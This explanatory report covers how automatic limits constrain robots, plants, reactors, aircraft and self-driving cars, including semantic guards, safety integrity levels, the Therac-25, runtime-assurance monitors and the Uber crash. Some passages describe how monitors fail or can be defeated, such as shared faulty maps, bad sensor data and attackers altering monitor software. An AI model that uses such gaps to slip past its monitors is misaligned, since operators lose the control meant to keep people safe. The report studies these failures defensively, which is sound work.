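The main objection to limits based on meaning is that they inherit the errors of the model that perceives the scene. If the camera misses the exit sign, neither a constitution nor a temporal-logic constraint will protect the exit. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In one trial, the robot was told to find and collide with a person. RoboGuard let it explore at first because the map showed no people, and wrote a constraint only after the robot found someone.

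The objection is strongest when the planner and the guard share a map, as in Or's warehouse. Suppose the planner produces an unsafe plan once in 1,000 tasks and the guard misses 2.3% of unsafe plans. If the two errors are unrelated, an unsafe plan gets through about once in 43,000 tasks. If both errors come from the same missing label, the guard misses every unsafe plan, and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

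Supporters of these limits can reply that physical limits back them up. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together give more protection. If the model overlooks a person, a force limit can still keep the collision gentle. But physical limits wouldn't stop a robot from pouring the bleach, because it can do that without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

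For some of these hazards, the people responsible for the building can replace the model's judgement with a fixed limit. A fire exit does not move, so they can mark it once on the map and forbid the robot to stop within two metres of it, which works like a small geofence. They can keep bleach in a cupboard that the robot cannot open. The remaining hazards depend on combinations nobody can mark in advance, such as a dish containing peanuts and a guest who is allergic to them. For those, the model's judgement may be the only automatic protection.

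### What a rule could demand today

A regulator could already require a check on every tool call, in software that the planner cannot bypass and users' requests cannot influence. It could require limits on speed, force and position that hold even if every language model on the robot fails, and zones or locks for stationary hazards. It could also require a record of each decision. According to Or, this record might include the proposed action, the constraints, the evidence about the scene and the result of the check, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened.

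Rules could also require manufacturers to publish test results for the model and settings they sell, with missed and false interventions reported separately. The tests would need far more than ten safe tasks. If a robot completes 300 representative safe tasks without a wrong refusal, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrong refusals is below 1%.

A rule cannot yet require that a robot never carry out a harmful instruction, because nobody could show that a machine complies. The best model in Cui and colleagues' test made a fully correct decision only about six times in ten, and no one has a complete list of harmful situations to test against. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause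 death, injury or property damage.

If a misunderstanding could kill someone and no physical limit would catch it, as when a robot prepares medicines, the rule should either require a person to confirm the action or bar the robot from the task. For other tasks, a check based on meaning is worth requiring as an additional safeguard, if it doesn't interrupt so often that people turn it off.

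## Setting how reliable a limit must be

In simulation, a robot guarded by RoboGuard still produced unsafe plans for 2.3% of harmful requests. Whether that is good enough depends on how often people make such requests and how much harm each request could cause. Engineers in process plants have long faced the same question about valves and pressure switches. They start with how much harm people will tolerate and work out from that how often the limit may fail.

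The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both deal with functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what a safety function must do, such as shut a valve at a certain pressure, from how likely it must be to do it.

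### From tolerable risk to a failure probability

The designer estimates the harm that would occur without the limit, subtracts what other protections would prevent, and assigns the remainder to the safety function.

Suppose the ordinary controls on a pressurised tank fail about once in ten years, and the pressure then rises until the tank bursts. Someone is close by 10% of the time, and half of the bursts with someone close by kill that person. Without a limit, the tank would cause:

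0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 deaths a year

If the tolerable figure is 0.00001 deaths a year, the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is:

0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002

The limit may therefore fail at most once in 500 demands, counting failures of the sensor, the logic and the valve together. The valve alone would use up that allowance if it stuck once in 250 years on average and was tested once a year, because it would stay stuck for an average of six months before a test found the fault.

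The standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, and 0.002 falls in level 2. The ranges below come from a reference poster by PR electronics, an equipment maker.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
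| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The right-hand column is for safety functions that must act more than once a year, such as the separation limit on a robot that people walk past all day. If that limit fails, somebody will soon be in danger, so the designer needs to know how often it fails. Suppose one such failure in 100 causes a death. To meet the same target as for the tank, the limit can fail dangerously at most 0.001 times a year. For a robot that runs continuously, that is about 0.11 times per million hours, which is at the strict end of level 2.

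The result depends heavily on the inputs. If someone is always near the tank, the limit is allowed to fail only once in 5,000 demands, which is level 3. If an independent relief valve prevents nine in ten bursts, the limit is allowed to fail once in 50, which is level 1. A rule should therefore require the designer to record these assumptions and recalculate when they change, because the level alone does not show them.

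Software with no safety role can change them too. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor's safety systems to act. If demands on the tank's limit doubled in the same way, the expected deaths would double even though the limit was unchanged.

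### Where tolerable-risk figures come from

The IEC standards let companies and regulators decide how much risk is tolerable. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), the fifth part of IEC 61508, describes several methods for choosing a safety integrity level, to be selected according to the industry and the circumstances. IEC (2016) gives a calibration for process plants based on "typical criteria", but only as an example.

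Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the upper limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. It regards risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits and that level, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A company that caps a worker's total risk at 1 in 10,000 and counts ten separate hazards might allow 1 in 100,000 for each, the target in the tank example.

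Such figures partly reflect the risks people already run in dangerous jobs. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records in a similar way and concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists challenged this reasoning in 1978, arguing that people can live with a risk without approving of it. Many of the people they surveyed thought existing risks were too high. Economists may object to any fixed figure and prefer to compare the cost of each improvement with the lives it saves, as in the rail and car analyses.

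The psychologists' objection is strongest for bystanders, who never agreed to the risk. Small risks also add up when machines are mass-produced. If 200,000 delivery robots each caused 0.00001 deaths a year, a target that sounds strict for one tank, together they would kill two people a year. For machines sold in large numbers, a regulator should decide how many deaths the whole fleet may cause and divide that by the number of machines to set the target for each one.

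### Why the limit must be separate from the controls

The tank calculation assumes that the safety function still works after the ordinary controls have failed. But suppose both use the same pressure sensor, and one in ten control failures happens because this sensor sticks at a low reading. The controls then let the pressure rise, and the safety function doesn't detect it. These failures alone would cause 0.0005 deaths a year, fifty times the target, however reliable the valve is.

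A shared power supply can have the same effect unless the valve closes by itself when the power fails. Shared software is harder to notice. The controls and the safety function may run on different computers but contain the same faulty code or receive the same bad update.

Backups can also share weaknesses. If two sensors each fail on 2% of demands for unrelated reasons, both fail on 0.04%. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a technician calibrating both wrongly, both fail on about 0.23%, nearly six times as often. IEC (2010), the sixth part of IEC 61508, gives a method for estimating these common-cause failures in hardware.

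IEC 61511 also restricts how much a designer may rely on the ordinary controls. The designer must assume that these controls fail dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless they meet the requirements for safety functions. If the designer counts them as protection against some other failure, they can be claimed to prevent at most nine in ten hazardous events. The same ceiling would be sensible for a learned controller, and generous if nobody has measured how often the controller fails.

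### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced separate hardware limits with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that caused deaths and serious injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient received many times the intended dose. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), the machine relied on its computer alone to prevent this and had no hardware interlock to catch a software error.

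In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator entered X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it registered only part of a correction made during that time. It moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength, and both patients died.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the older machine's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. This is unusually direct evidence for a separate limit, because the same error occurred in machines with and without one.

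In February 1987 AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, announced changes that included a hardware circuit to detect unsafe radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as independent protection against both hardware failures and software errors. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist. An inspector who finds a hardware backup should therefore check what activates it.

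### Whether a probability can describe a software error

Before the accidents, AECL's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

Critics of failure probabilities can argue that no justification was possible. Valves wear out, and engineers can calculate a failure rate from records of thousands of them. A software error is in every copy from the day of release and causes the same failure whenever the same inputs arrive with the same timing. A probability can describe how often those inputs arrive, but that frequency depends on the users. At Tyler, the error appeared only once an operator had learned to type fast enough to make a correction within eight seconds.

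The standards largely reflect this point. They use failure rates mainly for random hardware faults and treat software errors as systematic faults, which developers must prevent through how they specify, write, check and change the software. Higher levels require stricter methods. The standards also set minimum amounts of redundancy, so a designer cannot reach a high level just by citing a low failure rate for one part. ABB, an engineering company that assesses such systems, says verifying a level is "far more than a quantitative exercise".

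This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Careful methods remove errors, but they do not establish that software written for level 3 fails one-tenth as often as software written for level 2. For software, the level is mainly evidence of how carefully the developers worked. A regulator should therefore prefer a simple hardware limit wherever one is adequate.

These methods work less well for learned components, because they assume that somebody wrote a detailed specification and can trace the code back to it. The software tables in IEC 61508 recommend against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the British nuclear regulator commissioned, says that it may be very difficult to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data. Further training can also change how often the model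 fails, so an estimate may be out of date after the next update.

A safety integrity level also cannot correct a badly chosen limit. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as an omitted condition, and that the coding errors in the Therac-25 were fairly unusual. The Japanese rail curves with speed thresholds set too high would have been just as dangerous with level 4 equipment. The probability of failure on demand also excludes false interventions, so a rule needs a separate requirement for those.

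### Reactor protection systems

A reactor protection system automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a set value. Under US design criteria, the system must still work after any single failure, and it must go to a safe state if it loses power. If it shares a part with the ordinary controls, it must still meet all its requirements after that part fails.

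A common arrangement has four separate channels and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem. One faulty channel can then neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. Four identical channels could still share a design error, so designers also use diversity, such as having one set of channels measure pressure and another temperature. US power reactors must also have backup equipment of a different design in case the main system fails to act.

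In their joint paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect these principles to still apply to AI, so that safety never depends wholly on one element. The paper recommends the simplest technology that will do the job, and warns that the consequences of failure may make AI "very challenging to justify" in some applications. It is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance.

More recently, the US and British nuclear regulators have indicated that an operator could apply to use AI under their existing rules, but neither says that an AI-based protection system would pass. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found the existing framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. (Its website now calls the technology "super intelligence", a change that NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes to an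 executive order of September 2026.) ONR (2026), the British regulator, similarly calls its own framework well suited to AI.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is less encouraging on that question. It reports that research has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It also reports signs that operators may be able to show that some systems containing AI are safe enough if the overall design is right. The project behind the report examined AI that inspects X-ray images of welds and AI that sorts radioactive waste, both much easier to check than a system that must shut down a reactor within seconds.

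Adelard suggests ways to use AI without relying on it entirely. An AI function could shut equipment down when it detects trouble, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. Alternatively, a simple set of rules could veto a complex model's decisions. Adelard rates the risk higher when conventional monitors cannot detect the AI's failures because its wrong answers can look plausible.

How reliable the backup must be depends on how much the AI is assumed to reduce the risk. If an AI function on the tank stopped nine in ten dangerous pressure rises, a level 1 backup would be enough, but if it stopped none, the tank would need a level 2 backup. Until someone can establish the AI's failure rate, the backup should meet the level required without the AI. The AI may still be worth having because it can act earlier and more gently, though its false alarms could shut the plant down.

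### AI in industrial plants and power grids

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cyber security agency CISA, took a similar position on factories, water plants and other infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It gives their unreliability as the reason, including their tendency to invent plausible but false information.

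The guidance accepts some uses of AI near machinery, such as predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and controllers that run small trained models. But it advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, which would weaken the manual fallback.

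CISA also tells operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. If the pump has one real fault a year, staff will see about nine false alarms for every real one, and may start to ignore all alarms.

The guidance is voluntary, and no successor seems to have appeared. A later joint advisory from US agencies deals with attackers, who are using AI to write scripts that break into a widely used family of industrial controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

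Attacks undermine the probability calculation because an attacker can create a hazard and disable the safety function at the same time. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, and the plant shut down when some of them detected a fault. A safety function therefore needs to be separate from the plant's network as well as from its sensors and power supply. The December guidance applies the same reasoning to AI by favoring designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in.

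Power grids already use machine learning, mostly to advise people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes uses in running and planning the Texas grid. Protection equipment disconnects a faulty line within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to act on advice. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by power engineers, lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay, for example when a fallen line touches dry ground.

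The case for AI is stronger here than in a reactor protection system, because the network can detect a hazard that the conventional limit misses. If the ordinary relay stays in place and the network can only disconnect the line, the public is no worse off than before when the network misses a fault. A false detection cuts off electricity to homes, including those of people on ventilators, so the rate of false detections should determine whether the network may disconnect a line by itself or only alert an operator.

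## Enforcing limits on learned controllers in aircraft

Aircraft engineers have an established design, called runtime assurance, in which a few simple rules can veto a complex model. Adelard suggests the same approach for nuclear plants. An aircraft has to keep flying after a veto, whereas a reactor can shut down, so runtime assurance also includes a second, simpler controller that can take over.

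### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The primary controller does the normal flying. It can be a neural network, a complicated conventional program or a human pilot, and it doesn't have to be proven safe. A monitor watches the aircraft, a backup controller can carry out a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a hover, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

Suppose a neural network is flying a delivery drone near a closed zone. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a procedure that the drone would repeat many times a second:

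1. The network proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later, and how fast it would be moving, if it obeyed.
3. Starting from that predicted point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks whether the drone would stop before the boundary.
4. If it would, the switch lets the network's command through. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

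The monitor checks only that the backup would still succeed after the next command. Because this check does not depend on how the network works or whether its plan is sensible, developers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof that the drone stays out of the zone.

The switch also needs a rule for when to return control to the network after an intervention. If it returns control as soon as the drone is safe again, the network may steer the drone straight back towards the boundary, and control can alternate rapidly between the network and the backup. Some designs avoid this by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as having a clear path ahead.

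In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues named it the Simplex architecture. In 2001 Sha summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM published a version for uncrewed aircraft, standard F3269, in 2017, and a broader edition for aircraft systems in general in 2021.

F3269 adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor relies on it. It also requires developers to ensure that, in every condition in which the learned controller will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If the only monitor for some hazard uses a camera that does not work in the dark, the developers must add another monitor or keep the learned controller out of use at night.

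### Acting while the backup can still succeed

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe, because no driver or computer could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the states a limit allows from the smaller set of states that are safe. A monitor that acts only after the car leaves the allowed states will always act too late to prevent the crash.

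Engineers often describe the safe set with a function, h(x), where x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The state is safe when h(x) is zero or more. For a drone flying straight at a boundary, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h(x) = distance to boundary − speed × delay − speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A drone flying towards the boundary at 14 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 14² ÷ 10 = 19.6 metres to stop. If it starts braking 20 metres from the boundary, it just stays inside. But if sensing, calculation and the motors' response take 0.2 seconds in total, the drone covers 2.8 metres before it begins to slow. This increases its stopping distance to 22.4 metres, so it crosses the boundary at about 4.9 metres per second even under full braking.

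| Speed | Distance needed without delay | Distance needed with 0.2 s delay | h(x) with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 19.6 m | 22.4 m | −2.4 m |
| 13 m/s | 16.9 m | 19.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12 m | 8 m |

With the delay, the highest safe speed at 20 metres is about 13.2 metres per second. If the monitor's calculation left out the delay, the drone could reach 14.1 metres per second.

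A Simplex switch does nothing until h is almost zero and then brakes hard. A **control barrier function** allows a gentler response. It is a function h for which the machine can always find a command that satisfies this condition:

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and grows with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly, but α(h) shrinks to zero at the boundary, where h may not fall at all.

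For the drone, leaving out the delay to keep the algebra short, the condition becomes:

acceleration towards the boundary ≤ braking × (k × h ÷ speed − 1)

With k set at 1 per second, h is 10 metres when the drone is flying at 10 metres per second, and the right-hand side is zero, so the drone may hold its speed but not increase it. At 14 metres per second, h is only 0.4 metres, and the drone must brake at 4.86 metres per second squared or more, which is nearly its maximum. At 5 metres per second, it could accelerate at up to 12.5 metres per second squared, so the limit would rarely affect it.

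The software then chooses the permitted command closest to the network's output. If the network commands the drone flying at 10 metres per second to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the software changes the acceleration to zero and leaves the rest of the command unchanged. As long as h is zero or more, the drone can always satisfy the condition by braking fully, which keeps h constant.

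The function h has to include speed. If h were only the distance to the boundary, its rate of change at any instant would depend on the drone's current speed and not on the new command, so the condition would give the same result for good and bad commands.

Finding a suitable h is easy for a drone flying in a straight line and very hard for a fighter jet. For complicated machines, engineers often have the monitor simulate the backup during flight, as in the four steps above. The simulation has to end somewhere the machine can stay safely. A drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a path it can repeat, such as a circle. Longer simulations are more vulnerable to errors in the sensors and in the model of the aircraft.

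### How the F-16 avoids the ground

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

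Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the primary controller. Its one recovery manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually simulates this manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the path would touch the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system takes over. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

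The timing comes from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still missed the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds. A system that acts only when less time than that remains should not bother an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

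Waiting this long uses up margin that could absorb an error, but acting earlier would have its own cost. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements in an unexpected order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a part it depends on has failed.
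2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay out of landings, and pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. Pilots also already knew the manoeuvre from training, which helped.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system took nearly three decades to develop. The U.S. Air Force reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were typical of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that the manoeuvre fails less than about once in 560 demands, which is good enough for safety integrity level 2 but not level 3.

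The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014 and had it on more than 600 by 2016. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has since saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install it on its own F-16s.

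These Auto GCAS saves are unusually strong evidence for a machine-enforced limit, because in each case investigators could see what the aircraft was about to do. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers. A trained pilot seldom comes close to hitting the ground, so the system rarely has to intervene. A poorly trained network might need its monitor to intervene every few minutes, in situations no pilot would get into.

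### Learned controllers behind monitors

The best-known flights of learned controllers were on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Machine-learning software first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take over at any time, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

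This is encouraging evidence about the software, but it is little evidence about automatic backups. The final backup was a highly trained person who watched the whole flight and never intervened, so the flight did not test whether the switch and the backup work. The programme made 21 flights in its first ten months and kept changing the software between them, so no version had a long record.

Research on learned flight controllers often relies on a human backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft whose flight controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from the engineers' model. Over about two decades of flights, a safety pilot has served as the recovery function for anything that goes wrong. In an example from the new standard, an automatic monitor limits a learning autopilot in a small plane, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot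 or take the controls.

Fully automatic monitors have been tested more on small machines. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* describes a test in which de Niz, Andersson and Moreno of Carnegie Mellon University flew a miniature drone inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for the learned software because the researchers considered both unpredictable. The monitor replaced any command that would have taken the drone too close to the fence.

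The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets anyone on the internet run code on its small wheeled robots. Its staff cannot check every program that users send in, so a control barrier function changes commands just enough to prevent collisions. The laboratory treats each program as a black box, so its situation is close to that of a regulator facing a neural network. But the robots move on a flat floor of 12 by 14 feet, where cameras track them precisely and a stopped robot is safe.

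Engineers can also use a monitor during training, to keep the network from crashing the aircraft as it learns by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out how best to combine a monitor with training. A developer should know how the network behaves with the monitor switched off, because a network that has always had a monitor may have had no reason to learn to stay away from the limit.

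### Whether a monitor lowers the standard for the learned part

Before an aircraft flies, aviation authorities traditionally want evidence that each piece of its software was developed in a way that makes dangerous errors unlikely. Developers of neural networks struggle to provide this evidence. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) presents runtime assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for such software.

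The standard therefore relaxes the requirements for the learned part but not for the function it performs. Developers first determine the level of assurance the function needs. If an error could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet level A, the highest, but the network need not. Nagarajan and colleagues hope this will let developers update the network after approval with little new certification work.

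Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious, and intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the primary controller, not to replace it entirely. The reliability required of passenger aircraft supports their caution, since catastrophic failures must be kept to about one in a billion flight hours. If a network gives a command that would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup together may fail only once in a million demands, ten times stricter than the strictest figure for safety integrity level 4. If the network does so once in 100,000 hours, one failure in 10,000 demands is enough. But showing this level of network reliability by testing alone would take about 300,000 flight hours without a dangerous command.

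For small drones over empty land, the target is much easier to meet. European rules for medium-risk drone flights scale the requirements to the danger of each operation. The German Aerospace Center used this approach in a study of low-flying cargo aircraft. If the aircraft crosses its geofence, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area, so it may be lost but is unlikely to come down on anyone.

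The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes to begin with lower-risk uses and build on experience. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once in service, from "learning" AI, which does. This distinction matters for monitors too, because a developer can measure once how often a network triggers its monitor and rely on that rate only if the network is fixed.

EASA classifies AI systems by how autonomous they are. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on detailed proposals for AI trustworthiness, the first step towards turning that guidance into rules. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly defining how companies should develop machine-learning components for aircraft, in a project called ARP6983/ED-324. The project concentrates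 on models that finish training before installation.

None of these documents gives general permission for a neural network to fly an aircraft. A manufacturer that relies on a monitor still has to agree with the authority, case by case, on what the monitor protects and how good it must be. The authority should relax its requirements for the network only for hazards the monitor covers. For example, a monitor that prevents an aircraft from crashing into the ground cannot detect that the network is lining up to land on the wrong runway.

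### Three assumptions that can fail

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the monitor has accurate data on the aircraft's state. The drone at 13 metres per second has half a metre to spare. If its satellite position puts it 3 metres farther from the boundary than it really is, it crosses the boundary by 2.5 metres while the monitor calculates that it is still inside. If an F-16's navigation system wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, a recovery manoeuvre could roll it over and pull it into the ground.

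Auto GCAS checks its sensors for missing signals and implausible values, and does not act if it finds a failure. This works because a pilot is still flying. If a learned controller is flying instead, it has no enforced limits once the monitor stops acting. Rules for such aircraft should require a backup for when the monitor's sensors fail, such as a landing controlled with separate instruments.

The monitor also needs an accurate model of how the aircraft responds. If a tailwind or a heavy parcel cuts the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 13 metres per second needs 23.7 metres to stop instead of 19.5. Engineers can require the barrier condition to hold for the worst disturbance they expect. If they assume the weaker braking from the start, the highest safe speed at 20 metres falls from 13.2 to 11.9 metres per second. The drone then has to fly slower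 even on calm days, and a disturbance worse than they allowed for can still push it past the limit.

The model has to include the computer's own timing. The monitor on the Carnegie Mellon drone used a logic program that sometimes took too long to answer. De Niz and colleagues added a timer that ordered the drone to hover just before each deadline, and in their experiments this kept the drone inside the fence when the monitor was late. An attacker could defeat both the monitor and the timer by changing the software, so de Niz runs them in a protected part of the computer that keeps working even if the rest crashes (*Verifying Drones with Enforcers*, 2019).

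The hardest assumption to guarantee is that a backup is always available. A drone with an almost flat battery cannot hover for long, and a jet flying too slowly cannot pull up. Two limits can also conflict. In *Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Andersson, de Niz and Moreno (2019) gave two drones a fence and a minimum separation, each of which worked by itself. When one drone approached, the other backed away until it reached the fence. It then stopped and let the drones come too close if the fence had priority, or flew out through the fence if separation did.

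Engineers can combine such limits in one system that looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies them all. A US programme did this for collisions with the ground and with other aircraft, so that a jet avoiding another plane does not dive into a hill. Hobbs and colleagues say this finds better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to check and upgrade, but someone has to decide in advance which limit the aircraft will break when it cannot keep them all. Manufacturers should include that ranking in what they submit for approval, because in the worst cases it determines who is at risk.

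## Choosing what a vehicle does when it reaches a limit

Whether stopping is safer than carrying on depends on the machine and on what surrounds it.

| Machine | If it stops at once | Usual safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | It stands still | Brakes on | Brakes that engage without power |
| Car in traffic | Other cars may run into it | Parked off the road | Brakes, steering and sensors |
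| Drone over a crowd | It hovers until the battery runs out, or falls if the motors stop | Landed on clear ground | Motors, battery and positioning |
| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stop | Landed on a runway | Nearly everything, perhaps for hours |

Even a factory arm can't always stop safely. If it stops after pinning someone against a table, it may keep pressing on them until somebody releases it.

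A car that stops on a motorway becomes a hazard. A driver following at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 50 mph.

A drone over a crowd can hover while it waits for instructions, but it must leave while it still has enough charge to reach clear ground. If a motor fails over the crowd, the drone may have no safe state, so the limit has to keep it away from the crowd in the first place.

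For an aircraft, the difficulty is how long the backup has to keep working. A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a 1 in 18 million chance of failing during a two-second pull-up, but a 1 in 10,000 chance during an hour's flight to an airport.

### The minimal risk condition

The car industry calls a self-driving car's safe state the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. This can happen when the car breaks down, its driving software fails, a human driver ignores a request to take over, or the car leaves its operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions its makers designed it for.

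An automated car that reaches a limit performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets requirements for the two simplest, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. A straight stop needs little more than brakes, so it remains available after most failures, but on a bend it takes the car out of its lane. Pulling onto the shoulder or driving to a car park leaves the car in a better place, but the car must rely for longer on sensors and software that may be the reason it is stopping.

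Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition of a "minimal risk condition" does not guarantee that the risk is as low as it could be. A car stopped across a railway line could meet the definition.

### Uber in Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

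The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

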